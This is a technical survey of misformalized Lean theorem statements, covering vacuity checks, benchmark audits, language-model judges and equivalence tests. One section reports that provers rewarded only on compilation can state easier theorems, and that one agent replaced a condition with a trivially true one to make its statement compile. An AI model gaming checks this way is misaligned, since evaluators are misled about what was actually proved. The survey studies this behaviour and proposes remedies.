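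Mei and Douglas are formalizing the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions (DLMF), an online reference work from the US standards institute NIST. Formula 7.13.5 approximates the zeros of the Fresnel integral C(z), which is the integral of cos(πt²/2) from 0 to z. It concerns zeros x + iy with x and y both positive, and the DLMF lists them by increasing absolute value. For the nth zero, x is close to √(4n − 1), and y shrinks towards 0 as n grows. The Lean version assumed a sequence `z` of such zeros with two further properties:

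```
(hmono : StrictMono (fun n ↦ (z n).re))
(hall : ∀ w : ℂ, cfresnelC w = 0 →
    0 < w.re → 0 < w.im → ∃ n, z n = w)
```

The sequence must include every zero in the quadrant, in order of increasing real part. But if x + iy is a zero, so is its mirror image y + ix. By the DLMF's approximation, y is about 0.07 for the hundredth zero and becomes arbitrarily small for later ones. The mirror images therefore have real parts arbitrarily close to 0, so no zero has the smallest real part and the sequence can't have a first term.

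The theorem's proof compiled. Back-translation, in which one model translates the Lean statement into English and another compares the result with the source, rated the statement "faithful". All the other judges in the comparison also accepted it, and only the vacuity check detected the contradiction. This is weaker evidence for the check than it seems, because Mei and Douglas built the check after a review of this same proof had revealed the contradiction.

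They trace the fault to using real parts where the DLMF has absolute values. But changing `hmono` to absolute values would not remove the contradiction. A zero and its mirror image have the same absolute value, so no strictly increasing sequence of absolute values can include both. The statement also has to exclude the mirror images, for example by requiring y < x.

When a proof compiles for `VacQ` without `sorry` or extra axioms, the hypotheses are contradictory. Occasionally that is intended, as in Lean's own `absurd`, which takes a proof of A and a proof of not-A and returns whatever the user needs. Mei and Douglas's vacuity check raised false alarms because it also flags statements that a trivial tactic can prove. On Beyond Compilation, a set of graduate-level problems, it flagged 11 statements that the dataset labels correct, and expert review found one real defect and ten false alarms.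 The `VacQ` test could not have produced these false alarms because the dataset has no proofs.

The test needs a finished proof, which is a serious limitation. Mei and Douglas planted impossible hypotheses in 20 statements, and their vacuity check flagged none of them, probably because the altered statements had no proofs to test. Back-translation caught all 20. Even with a proof, the test can miss a contradiction that the proof doesn't use. If the conclusion of `broken` were x < 1, a proof could derive it from x < 0 alone. That proof would not compile for `VacQ`, although the hypotheses would still be contradictory.

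### Finding something that satisfies the hypotheses

Another way to rule out a contradiction is to exhibit an object that satisfies every hypothesis. For the corrected C6, n = 1 and the word …aabaabaab… satisfy them all, since the word's minimal period is 3 and 3 > 2¹. An attempt to verify this example against the original hypotheses in Lean would have failed at N' = 0. *Bennett's Conjecture in Lean 4* (2026) applies the technique to philosophy. It states axioms from Spinoza's *Ethics* as conditions on an abstract collection of things, then constructs kernel-checked models to show that certain propositions do not follow from the axioms.

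The example should be typical, because the one-term sequence would pass this test too. Such an example can be hard to build. For formula 7.13.5, even a corrected version would require a proof that the infinite list of zeros exists.

Model finders automate the search for examples. Isabelle's Nitpick looks for counterexamples to a lemma by translating it into a problem for a SAT solver, a program that searches for true/false values that make a logical formula true. By default, it tries sizes from 1 to 10 for any type that the lemma leaves open. For the false lemma that every function with a left inverse is onto, it finds a counterexample from a one-element type to a two-element type. Its manual, *Picking Nits* (Blanchette 2025), also explains how to test a set of axioms by stating the lemma "False" under them and running Nitpick. A counterexample to "False" is a model of the axioms. If Nitpick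 finds none, Blanchette treats this only as an indication that the axioms might be contradictory.

Infinite types are the main difficulty. Nitpick considers a finite set of natural numbers and treats the rest as unknown. It therefore cannot confirm even the hypothesis that n + 1 ≠ n for every n. Any counterexample it reports under that hypothesis is "potentially spurious". Some hypotheses have only trivial finite models. *Trace-Tree Magmas* gives infinite models for 28 equations whose finite models all have a single element, so a search for a larger finite model would always fail.

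Lean has had less of this support than Isabelle. In *Model finding/Automatic counter example generation in Lean*, a forum discussion begun by Bayer (2024), users compared SlimCheck, Lean's random tester, with Isabelle's Quickcheck, a lightweight tester that runs in the background, and with Nitpick. Eric Wieser pointed out that SlimCheck could only handle decidable properties, those for which Lean has a procedure that returns yes or no. Nunchaku, a model finder from the same tradition as Nitpick, can sometimes also show that no model exists, according to *Extending Nunchaku to Dependent Type Theory* (2016). Le Hénaff (2018) connected it to Lean in *Research Internship Report*, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues mention a more recent link called Chako. These links have not become standard tools. *Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4* (2026), which ports an Isabelle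 project, reports that Lean 4 still has no counterpart to Nitpick. It records the results of 65 Nitpick runs as comments and repeats the experiment outside Lean.

Newer tools focus on disproving false theorems. *Lean Disprove* gives coding agents a command that chooses among methods such as enumeration, random sampling and external solvers, then assembles a Lean proof of the negation. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) train language models to propose counterexamples and prove in Lean that they work. A vacuous theorem has no counterexamples, so to expose the fault, these tools must be run on the claim that the hypotheses imply `False`, as with Nitpick, rather than on the theorem itself.

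### Trying the theorem and its negation

*FaithformBench* (2026), a benchmark for translating mathematical reasoning into formal language, gives a prover two attempts at each theorem and at its negation. The outcome is "proved", "refuted" or "inconclusive". The negation covers the whole theorem, including its hypotheses, so refuting a theorem means showing that something satisfies the hypotheses but violates the conclusion. A vacuous theorem can't be refuted and would count as "proved".

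Another test keeps the hypotheses and negates only the conclusion. If both the original and the negated version can be proved, the hypotheses are contradictory. A proof of the negated version alone doesn't show whether the hypotheses are contradictory or the theorem is false. *Ax-Prover* (2025) gives an example in which a faulty translation said that four different primes, chosen from 1 to 7 and 9, must add up to 190. The AI prover kept the hypotheses and proved that the equation was false. The theorem is false rather than vacuous, because 2, 3, 5 and 7 satisfy the hypotheses and add up to 17. The paper calls the premises contradictory and concludes that the original theorem was unprovable, but contradictory premises would have made it provable.

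### Why no test is complete

No program can recognize contradictory hypotheses in every case. A theorem about a number k might assume that a certain computer program halts after k steps. This hypothesis is contradictory exactly when the program runs forever, so a complete test would determine whether any given program halts, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. Individual cases can also be extremely hard. A theorem that assumes aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for positive integers a, b, c and n with n > 2 is vacuous, but showing this requires a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

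## What audits of theorem-proving benchmarks found

Many of the faulty statements described so far come from benchmarks, the collections of formal problems on which developers test AI provers. Audits have tried to find out how common such faults are and how much they change the scores. They mostly concern six benchmarks:

- **miniF2F** has 488 competition problems, half for validation and half for testing. Seed-Prover solved 243 of the 244 test problems in July 2025, according to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of the field.
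- **ProofNet** has 371 exercises from undergraduate textbooks. Wizwand's *theorem proving*, a web page that collects reported scores, lists 47.3% on the test set for LongCat-Flash-Prover, with 32 attempts per problem.
- **ProverBench** has 325 problems, mostly from textbooks and tutorials. The same page lists 70.8% for the same prover.
- **FormalMath** is much larger, with 5,560 problems that range from olympiad questions to undergraduate theorems.
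- **CombiBench** has 100 combinatorics problems. *VERITAS* (2026), which ran its prover with the small model Claude Haiku 5.5, reports 17 solutions among the 55 problems that don't also ask for an answer.
- **PutnamBench** has 672 problems from the Putnam, a competition for undergraduates in the US and Canada. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026) reports that the company's prover had solved all 672 by August 2026.

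### Searching for risky patterns

Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited all of these except PutnamBench. They wrote 12 checkers, Lean programs that scan elaborated statements for patterns that often cause problems. For a subtraction a − b of natural numbers, a checker tries to prove b ≤ a from the theorem's hypotheses and reports a finding if it fails. For example, n − 3 passes if the hypotheses include 5 ≤ n, because `omega` can derive 3 ≤ n. Other checkers try to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses, or search small ranges, such as the integers from −10 to 10, for a counterexample.

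The checkers went through 13 released versions of the five benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in all, and reported 4,833 findings. The paper describes 398 of these as certified, meaning that a machine-checkable certificate shows the statement to be unprovable or vacuous. These are the results for nine of the versions:

| Version | Problems | Findings | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMath | 5,560 | 3,250 | 141 |
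| ProverBench | 325 | 370 | 208 |
| ProofNet, original | 371 | 82 | 5 |
| ProofNet#, corrected | 371 | 67 | 1 |
| miniF2F, Kaiyu Yang's port, 2023 | 488 | 79 | 13 |
| miniF2F, Kaiyu Yang's port, later | 488 | 135 | 6 |
| miniF2F-v2s, corrected | 488 | 181 | 8 |
| miniF2F, Harmonic's version | 485 | 74 | 0 |
| CombiBench | 100 | 78 | 1 |

Half of the certified findings, 199, are axioms in ProverBench. A prover can cite an axiom instead of proving anything, but a true axiom, like the earlier one about −a/(1 + a), doesn't make a theorem unprovable or vacuous. The other 199 findings are of different kinds, and most are in FormalMath.

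The total of 4,833 counts checker findings, not all of which are errors. A single statement can set off several checkers, and a checker can raise a false alarm because it fails to account for a variable's type already allowing only positive numbers. The team labelled 55 ProverBench warnings by hand and found 13 false alarms. Between the two states of Yang's port, total findings rose from 79 to 135 even though certified findings fell from 13 to 6. A language model's review cut ProverBench's total from 427 to 277, but the main count has only 370 findings for ProverBench before any such review, including 7 about natural-number subtraction, compared with 89 in the other count. The totals evidently depend a good deal on how the checkers are set up.

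The checkers also miss faults. They certify none in Harmonic's version of miniF2F, which includes a problem that defines a new operation by a ∗ b = a^b + b^a and asks for a proof that 2 ∗ 6 = 100. Harmonic's Lean statement is only 2⁶ + 6² = 100. It omits the defined operation but contains no risky pattern.

Dividing the findings by the number of problems would also be misleading because the audit counts many problems more than once. Seven of the 13 versions are copies of miniF2F, so its 488 problems account for 3,166 of the 10,318 entries. Two of these copies contain the same Lean statements, split differently into training, validation and test sets, and the audit counts their 74 findings twice. Counting each benchmark once would leave 6,844 problems.

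### Repairing miniF2F by hand

Ospanov and colleagues checked all of miniF2F by hand. They found errors in about 40% of the formal statements and changed more than 300 statements to remove errors and simplifications. Sixteen statements, including 13 in the test set, were unprovable. In one of these, the hypothesis is that r^(1/3) + 1/r^(1/3) = 3 for a real number r, and the conclusion is that r³ + 1/r³ = 5778. With the usual real cube root, the hypothesis implies that r is positive. For negative r, however, Mathlib uses the real part of a complex root, so (−8)^(1/3) equals 1 instead of −2. Some negative values of r therefore satisfy the hypothesis but not the conclusion, because r³ + 1/r³ is negative when r is negative.

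The team released two repaired versions. In v2s (for "simplified"), the English and the Lean agree, and the statement still supplies the answer. In v2c (for "competition"), the prover faces the problem as contestants did. One olympiad problem from 1997 asks which pairs of positive integers satisfy x^(y²) = y^x. The v2s statement lists the three pairs, while v2c leaves a blank for the prover to fill. All five provers that the team tested, with 32 attempts per problem, scored lower on the repaired test sets:

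| Prover | Original | v2s | v2c |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL | 50.0% | 41.0% | 38.1% |
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 58.2% | 48.4% | 46.3% |
| Kimina-Prover-Distill-7B | 65.2% | 59.0% | 57.0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 73.4% | 68.1% | 64.4% |
| Goedel-V2 | 82.0% | 74.2% | 72.5% |

The repaired versions also contain errors. One v2c problem in the paper is to find the value of an expression with logarithms. The English choices include 0, 1, 2 and log₂ 5, but the Lean choices are 2, 4, 6, 30 and 32. The theorem is still true because the answer is 2. Ammanamanchi and colleagues also report three counterexamples in v2s, although Ospanov and colleagues say they supply a formal proof for every problem. A statement cannot have both a counterexample and a formal proof, so either the teams examined different files or one of them is mistaken.

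Ospanov and colleagues also tested Herald, an AI system that translates English problems into Lean. An automated judge that relies on back-translation accepted Herald's translations for 97.5% of the original test problems, while Lean experts accepted 62.7%. The gap arose partly because the judge could approve any of 128 translations of a problem, whereas the experts looked only at the first one that compiled. If its mistakes were independent, a judge that wrongly accepts 3% of bad translations would approve at least one of 128 bad translations about 98% of the time. With a single translation per problem, the judge accepted 49.6% and the experts 55.3%.

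### Errors that surface after release

Tsoukalas (2024) announced *PutnamBench* on the Lean forum with 640 problems that his team had formalized by hand and cross-checked. Within 23 minutes, David Renshaw had found a suspicious statement in a figure of the team's paper. It introduced two conditions as arguments with default values, but in Lean an argument can take values other than its default. Eric Wieser found a statement about triangles in three-dimensional space that used volume for area, so every triangle had area zero. By March 2025 the statement used a two-dimensional measure, but Joseph Myers pointed out that this measure was based on the wrong notion of distance and still did not give ordinary areas.

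Users patched many such errors, but Logical Intelligence's prover, Aleph, later corrected 28 more statements, about 4% of the benchmark, and the maintainers accepted all the corrections. Earlier, with 668 problems solved, Logical Intelligence reported that Aleph had found counterexamples to 15 statements. The perfect score is therefore for a version of the benchmark that Aleph had helped correct.

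Myers had suggested looking for errors this way in the forum discussion begun by Zheng (2025), *Seed Prover 1.5 proves 11 / 12 Putnam 2025 in 9 hours*. He argued that once AI systems solve most of a benchmark, a problem that none of them can solve may be misformalized. This method is more likely to find false statements than statements that are easier than intended, because a prover can still prove the easier ones.

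Recent collections also contain misformalized statements. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes 50 statements that people formalized and reviewed before AI models audited them. The models found mistakes in 11 of the formalizations. In another seven cases, the published theorem was false as stated, usually because it omitted a trivial assumption. The team fixed all of these before release. The paper also notes that *Formal Conjectures*, which had 3,604 statements in October 2026, had merged 511 fixes for misformalizations. Some statements may have needed several fixes, so the fixes may cover fewer than one statement in seven.

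### How defects move scores

An unprovable statement lowers every prover's score because it counts toward the total but cannot be solved. To measure the effect, Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 unprovable statements from four datasets and ran two provers on both versions. Neither prover could solve any of the originals. After the corrections, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two. These provers would therefore have failed most of the 20 even if the statements had been correct from the start. Stronger provers presumably lose more points to such errors.

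Weakened theorem statements raise provers' scores. Poiroux and colleagues corrected ProofNet by hand to produce ProofNet#, restoring conditions and goals that the original had dropped. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report, without giving figures, that provers do worse on ProofNet# than on the original. In miniF2F, Ospanov and colleagues classed 45 test problems as excessively simplified. Goedel-V2 solved 42 of these before the statements were repaired and 36 afterward.

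False statements lower a prover's score and weakened ones raise it, so the two effects can cancel. Suppose a benchmark has 90 faithful statements, five false ones and five weakened ones. A prover solves 60 of the faithful statements, none of the false ones and all of the weakened ones, so it scores 65 out of 100. On a corrected version of the benchmark, it solves the same 60 statements, three of the formerly false ones and two of the formerly weakened ones. Its score is still 65, although the result has changed on six problems.

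Goedel-V2's results on miniF2F come close to this:

| Test problems | Number | Solved in original | Solved in v2s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprovable | 13 | 0 | 8 |
| Simplified | 40 | 37 | 33 |
| Excessively simplified | 45 | 42 | 36 |
| Total | 98 | 79 | 77 |

The eight gains nearly offset the ten losses, but Goedel-V2's score on the whole test set fell by 19 problems. If the three groups don't overlap, most of that drop came from the other 146 problems, so these repairs don't explain it.

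Defective statements can also hide differences between provers. Goedel-Prover-SFT and Kimina-Prover-Distill-7B each solved 33 of the 45 excessively simplified problems. On the repaired versions, Goedel-Prover-SFT solved 13 and Kimina-Prover-Distill-7B solved 24.

Faulty statements do less harm in training than in tests. Myers points out in the Tsoukalas discussion that AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover, learned by trying to prove and disprove each statement in a collection that included some wrong ones. Wieser agrees but objects to such statements in tests where provers are likely to be compared with people, because human contestants almost always get the correct question, which is usually harder than the faulty version.

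### Forks

A published score is hard to interpret without knowing which statements the prover received. Ammanamanchi and colleagues count five versions of miniF2F in wide use, and papers often don't specify which one the prover was tested on. The versions can differ mathematically. For the olympiad problem from 1962, one version has the inequality √(3 − x) − √(x + 1) > 1/2, while Harmonic's takes the square root of the whole left side. The upper bound on x is therefore 1 − √31/8 in the first version and 1 − √127/32 in Harmonic's.

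A score can sometimes rule out a version of miniF2F. The original test set has 13 unprovable statements, so no prover could validly prove more than 231 of its 244 problems, or 94.7%. Seed-Prover's score of 243 must therefore come from a corrected version. *From Solvers to Research* lists miniF2F results for more than 20 systems but warns that the list is not a ranking, because statements, library versions and search budgets differ.

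Other benchmarks have similar problems. PutnamBench had 640 problems in Lean at its release and 657 in March 2025. *Compile to Compress* (2026) used 660, and Aleph's perfect score covers 672. The Seed-Prover 1.5 report mentions "significant formalization issues" in CombiBench but, as Myers noted, apparently does not identify the revision it tested. A paper can avoid this ambiguity in one sentence. For example, *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) states that it used Kimina-Prover's revised release of miniF2F, which corrects several errors.

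Every correction to a benchmark makes older scores less comparable with new ones. Wieser thinks maintainers should correct benchmarks anyway, since updates to Lean and Mathlib also change how hard a problem is. He argues that if everyone kept testing on one old snapshot, developers would build provers that do well on it but are less useful to people working with current versions. The frozen releases of *Formal Conjectures*, described earlier, are a compromise between correcting errors and keeping scores comparable.

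### Release standards

Ammanamanchi and colleagues propose rules for anyone who publishes a benchmark:

- Declare problems with `proof_wanted` instead of `sorry`. Lean then checks that the statement makes sense but does not add it to the facts that later proofs can cite.
- Allow no axioms in problem files.
- Switch off `autoImplicit`.
- Run basic checkers for types and arithmetic.
- Publish the Lean and Mathlib versions for which the statements were written.
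- Check that the formal statement covers every part of the problem, with language models to pick out doubtful cases for human review.

Most of these take little effort, but only the last is meant to catch a missing equality case or a dropped definition, and people still have to do it. `proof_wanted` protects only the published file. The harness has to turn the problem back into an ordinary theorem to test a prover, and must then guard against shortcuts itself.

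*Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning* (2025) argues that benchmarks should include formal proofs as well as statements, noting that researchers were still finding unprovable theorems in miniF2F in April 2025, four years after its release. Requiring a formal proof of each statement would have exposed all 16 unprovable ones, though it would not reveal theorems that are too easy. Publishing proofs also risks letting language models learn the solutions in training, which is why Tsoukalas's team left them out of PutnamBench.

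## Checking that a formal statement matches its source

No formal proof can show that a formal statement matches a textbook problem, because a proof relates formal statements to each other and the textbook problem is not one. Someone could write a second formal version and prove that the two versions are equivalent, but the second version would then need the same comparison with the textbook. *AIPROVER* (Jana, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that translates research mathematics into Lean and divides the checking accordingly. Lean checks that a proof is valid and complete, while a judge decides whether the theorem matches its source. The paper gives undecidability as the reason for this division, meaning that no program can settle every question of logical equivalence. The more basic obstacle is that the source is in English, since undecidability also limits comparisons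 between two formal statements.

### Expert review

Researchers usually measure other checks against human reviewers, who disagree with each other. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had three blinded reviewers score Aristotle's Lean translations of textbook statements. Pairs of reviewers agreed on 76% to 91% of the translations.

Junk values cause some of the disagreements. One source statement is that a nonempty set of real n × n matrices contains the identity if it is closed under products and inverses. An AI agent's seemingly literal Lean translation is false because Mathlib defines the inverse of a singular matrix as 0, so the set containing only the zero matrix satisfies the hypotheses but doesn't contain the identity. The reviewers gave this translation 10, 5 and 2 points out of 10. A majority vote doesn't remove such errors. Checks in Lean showed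 that the majority had accepted at least three unfaithful translations, including one that omitted a necessary hypothesis, a ≤ b.

### Language models as judges

Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested language models on 92 problems with known labels. For each problem, a model answered six yes-or-no questions, one per type of error, for a total of 552 classifications. GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning found 91% of the errors (recall), but only 24% of the errors it reported were real (precision). Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a recall of 87% and a precision of 30%. The reported accuracies were 55% for GPT-5.2 and 68% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Together, these figures imply roughly 80 real errors among the 552 classifications, so a program that always answered "no error" would have been right about 85% of the time.

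The low precision is partly due to the scoring. The prompt requires the answer "no" if an error belongs to another category, so flagging a real fault under the wrong category counts as a false alarm.

The models did best on wrong definitions and on missing or extra assumptions, with F1 scores of about 0.5 out of 1. F1 combines precision and recall, so a low score can come from missed errors, false alarms, or both. On "formalization errors", such as contradictory premises or a dropped subgoal, GPT-5.2 scored 0.15 and Sonnet 0.18. GPT-5.2 scored only 0.10 on errors in the English problem itself. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend language models as a first screen before human review, but GPT-5.2 raised about 320 alarms for these 92 problems, so it would have saved the reviewers little work.

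Zhang and colleagues use a stricter rule, accepting a translation only if it compiles and both GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro give it at least 9 out of 10. Of Aristotle's 59 translations, this rule accepted 46, and the human majority judged 44 of those faithful. The majority also considered three of the 13 rejected translations faithful. The second judge adds little, since Gemini also accepted 1,309 of the 1,326 translations that GPT-5.2 accepted across all the systems tested.

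How much a rejection means also depends on how good the translator is. Let e be the share of compiling translations that are unfaithful, f the share of faithful ones that the judge rejects, and m the share of unfaithful ones that it accepts. The share of rejections that are real errors is then

e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f)

If a grader rejects 10% of faithful translations and accepts 10% of unfaithful ones, 79% of its rejections are correct when 30% of the translations are unfaithful, but only 8% are correct when 1% are unfaithful. Zhang and colleagues observed something similar when GPT-5.2 graded translations by two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-5.2 rejected 54 translations that compiled, but a second review classified only four as translation errors. Claude Opus 5.5 did the first stage of that review, so it partly judged its own work. But GPT-5.2 also gave different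 grades to the two translations in each of nine pairs that Lean proved equivalent, and this evidence doesn't depend on any reviewer.

### Back-translation and numerical tests

A judge who sees both the source and the Lean statement may read the intended meaning into the code. Back-translation reduces this risk because the judge reads an English version in place of the code, which a model wrote from the Lean alone, without its comments. Mei and Douglas planted 136 faults of eight kinds in statements about special functions, and back-translation flagged 128 of them. It did worst on statements that omitted part of their source, flagging 7 of 12, while GPT-5.5 flagged all 12 by comparing them directly with the source. Back-translation also flagged 13 of 17 errors from the project's own history.

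Their full method adds two mechanical checks, and a statement must pass all of them. One is the vacuity check described earlier. The other converts an equation into Python, evaluates both sides at sample points and compares the results. This table compares the full method with GPT-5.5 as a direct judge:

| Dataset | Method | Incorrect among accepted | Flagged among correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special functions | Full method | 4.8% | 45.1% |
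| | GPT-5.5 | 15.7% | 17.6% |
| Beyond Compilation | Full method | 1.9% | 38.4% |
| | GPT-5.5 | 4.4% | 11.4% |
| ProofNet | Full method | 9.2% | 14.7% |
| | GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 8.0% |

The full method accepts fewer bad statements but flags many more statements overall. The first dataset is biased toward it, because 76 of the 289 incorrect statements are errors the project originally found with the numerical or vacuity check. The false-alarm counts in the last column are too high. The labels for Beyond Compilation come from GPT-5.2, and when experts reviewed the flagged statements labelled correct, they found 61 defects and 35 false alarms.

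Many of those defects were in the source. One source claims that if f is holomorphic near the closed unit disk and f(0) ≠ 0, a single constant C satisfies

|1 − Σ f⁽ᵏ⁾(0)zᵏ / (k! f(0))| ≤ C|z|ᵐ⁺¹

for every m and every |z| ≤ 1, where k runs from 0 to m. If f(z) = eᶻ and m = 1, the left side is |z|. This would require C ≥ 1/|z| for z arbitrarily close to 0, which no constant satisfies. The Lean version says the same as the source, so the language models accepted it, and only the numerical check raised an alarm. That check detects false statements, whether or not they are faithful. It can't detect a true theorem that covers less than the source.

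### Equivalence with a reference

When a trusted formal version already exists, Lean can help compare a new statement with it. The BEq metric tests whether an automated search can find proofs that the two statements imply each other. Logical equivalence alone would be too weak a test, because any two true statements are equivalent, including Fermat's Last Theorem and 2 + 2 = 4. The version of BEq that Zhang and colleagues use therefore limits the proof search and checks that each proof uses the statement it assumes.

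A failed search does not show that the statements differ. Zhang and colleagues ran BEq on 183 pairs of translations that their judges had accepted, and it certified 113 as equivalent, including 67 of the 137 pairs whose translations were written differently.

Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SHADOWBENCH*, compared a refined version, BEq+, with two mathematicians' verdicts on AI translations of postgraduate and research-level mathematics. Only 40% of the translations that BEq+ accepted were faithful, and it accepted only 19% of the faithful ones. BEq+ compared the final theorems but ignored the supporting definitions that their meaning depends on. On undergraduate exercises from ProofNet, which need no extra definitions, the figures were 89% and 65%.

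The reference statement can also be wrong. Han and colleagues excluded 31% of ProofNet because of known faults in its reference statements and withdrew one of their own problems for the same reason.

### Test lemmas

Programmers test a function on inputs for which they know the right answer. Whoever writes a definition can test it the same way, by proving a few lemmas that must hold if it is correct. Trying to prove that 2 is prime would expose the `IsPrime` that excludes 2 and 3, and trying to prove that 1 + x + x² has only odd coefficients would have exposed the first version of `HasOddCoeffs`.

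Han and colleagues extend this idea to whole theorems. They break a reference statement into simpler statements, called shadows, that follow from it and together imply it. For the problem of the weights, one shadow could say that every whole number has a weighing and another that no number has two. A submission must imply each shadow. Aristotle's version would fail on the second because it left out uniqueness. The shadows together must also imply the submission, which catches submissions that claim more than the source.

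Each check is a fixed piece of Lean code, with its own proof, that the evaluator adds to the submitted file. Most of these proofs are a single step, so they normally work only if the submission has the right content. This stops an unrelated true theorem from passing.

The benchmark has 178 problems. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and a set of Lean tools called Numina-Lean-Agent, produced theorems and proofs that compiled for 110 (61.8%), but only 20 (11.2%) passed every check. Another 20 passed only the reverse check, which typically means the theorem statement dropped a conclusion or added an assumption.

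Compared with expert verdicts on other systems' output, the checks accepted 93% of the faithful translations and none of the unfaithful ones. A panel of three language models accepted only 9% of the faithful translations, and fewer than a quarter of the translations it accepted were faithful. The panel's results are far worse than those of Zhang and colleagues, probably because the material is longer and contains more definitions. On ProofNet, the same panel accepted 89% of the faithful translations, and 87% of the translations it accepted were faithful.

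Building the checks took about ten minutes per problem, with a language model writing the first draft. Han and colleagues keep them hidden so that developers can't train systems to pass them.

### Comparing independent translations

Without a reference, a reviewer can still compare several translations with each other. *Polya-Szego Lean 4 Formalization Benchmark* (igorrivin, 2026) includes the theorem that every convergent sequence has a subsequence whose terms are the partial sums of an absolutely convergent series. For the nth partial sum, GPT-5.4 summed over `Finset.range (n + 1)` and Claude Opus 4.6 over `Finset.range n`. The second range is empty when n = 0, so the first term of the subsequence must be 0. The constant sequence 1, 1, 1, ... has no such subsequence, so this version is false. An attempt to prove the two versions equivalent would fail and lead the reviewer to the mistake.

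Agreement between translations is weaker evidence, because models make the same mistakes. All seven models in that benchmark failed on a problem about equidistributed sequences, whose terms fall into each interval in proportion to its length. Most often, they divided the number of terms in the interval by n using natural-number division, which rounds down, so the proportion was always 0 or 1. Two translations with this fault could be equivalent and both wrong.

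### The Pólya–Szegő test

In the test of Aristotle described at the start, 97.6% of 823 problems had accepted proofs, but a judge that igorrivin does not name found correct statements for only 67.3%. The benchmark just mentioned, published three days earlier with 317 problems from the same book, used Claude Opus 4.6 as its only judge. The model read each problem with the book's solution and all seven translations, then judged each translation. Neither report describes a human check of the verdicts.

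The earlier benchmark gives some reasons for caution. The judge marked one translation of the subsequence theorem as only partly correct, although it was equivalent to the original. The text of 64 problems was corrupted, often because the problem and the solution didn't belong together. If the larger collection has similar faults, some of Aristotle's errors may come from bad input. In two of the three failures that igorrivin describes, Aristotle proved some auxiliary lemmas but never stated the main theorem, so those answers are incomplete rather than proofs of the wrong theorem.

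Zhang and colleagues provide better evidence about Aristotle, although from a smaller sample. They gave Aristotle 60 randomly chosen textbook statements, and it returned 53 translations that compiled. A majority of the three reviewers judged 47 of these (89%) faithful.

Other studies confirm a gap between the share of statements that compile and the share that judges accept, but its size varies widely. Zhang and colleagues measured gaps of 1.3 to 29.5 percentage points for eight other systems. In *SHADOWBENCH*, the gap for the best system was 50.6 points. *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026), which used a DeepSeek model as judge, rated 54% to 82% of statements faithful, depending on the system. The most common fault was covering only part of a multi-part statement.

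### When one system writes both statement and proof

Harmonic's *The AI agent that proves software correct* advertises that Aristotle can take a problem in English and write both the formal statement and the proof. A system that writes both can succeed by stating an easier theorem. According to Jana and colleagues, developers train most such models on whether Lean accepts the output, which doesn't depend on the source, so a proof of the wrong theorem earns the full reward.

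Compiler feedback can have a similar effect even when the system only has to write a statement. When Zhang and colleagues let a GPT-5.2 agent see Lean's error messages, the number of compiling statements rose from 54 to 203 out of 227. Their judges accepted only 127 of these, up from 45, so the number that compiled but failed review rose from 9 to 76. In a theorem about when an analytic function has a logarithm, an agent with this feedback replaced the condition on loops with one that is always true.

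One remedy is to also reward the model for preserving the source's meaning. Jana and colleagues give 0.30 points for a complete proof of the wrong theorem, 0.50 for a faithful statement with an incomplete proof and at least 0.90 for a faithful statement with a complete proof. But a complete proof still earns 0.60 if its statement gets half marks for meaning. The reward also needs a reliable judge. *MathForm* (2026) uses the same language-model prompt to filter training data, to reward the model and to evaluate it. If the model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes, the evaluation will count the resulting wrong statements as successes.

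A simpler remedy is to freeze the statement before anyone tries to prove it. Mei and Douglas do this before their proving agents start. *FormaTheoria* (2026) is a system that builds large Lean theories from published mathematics. In it, an agent that resolves conflicts may replace the proof of an approved theorem but must keep its statement. In Lean's benchmark lean-eval, people write the statements and comparator checks submissions against them. Jana and colleagues note that mathematicians also supplied the target statements for Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

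The definitions have to be frozen too, because otherwise a system could weaken the definition of a term in the theorem without changing the theorem's text. A frozen statement may be false, so the prover needs a permitted way to report this. In *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026), the proving agent can return "FALSE" instead of a proof. In Mei and Douglas's system, any statement that an agent then corrects must pass the checks again.

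## Formal statements of open problems and the Erdős cases

Formalizing the proof of a known theorem also tests the formal statement. If a hypothesis is missing, the proof usually gets stuck at the step that needs it. If the statement is too weak, much of the argument turns out to be unnecessary. An open problem has no known proof to use as a test. Nobody knows whether the conjecture is true either, so if Lean accepts a short proof or a small counterexample, it could be a discovery or the result of a misformalization.

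The intended meaning of an open problem can also be unclear. Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed thousands of problems in papers and letters, some of them ambiguously. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, collects them on his Erdős Problems website, which listed 565 solved and 652 open problems in August 2026. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes how Bloom worked out the most sensible version of the unclear ones. A Lean statement of an Erdős problem is often a translation of Bloom's version, so it can match the website and still differ from what Erdős meant.

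### How Formal Conjectures looks for errors

Google DeepMind's collection *Formal Conjectures* has 7,559 Lean statements, 3,424 of them from Erdős problems. The collection consists of 1,642 open research problems, 2,923 solved ones, and 2,994 supporting statements, such as textbook results and tests of definitions.

People who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics review every contribution. Contributors wrote the early statements by hand, but most now use AI tools, and reviewers use language models to compare each Lean statement with its source. The project also asks contributors to prove test lemmas for each new definition, and 98% of its 2,144 test lemmas have proofs.

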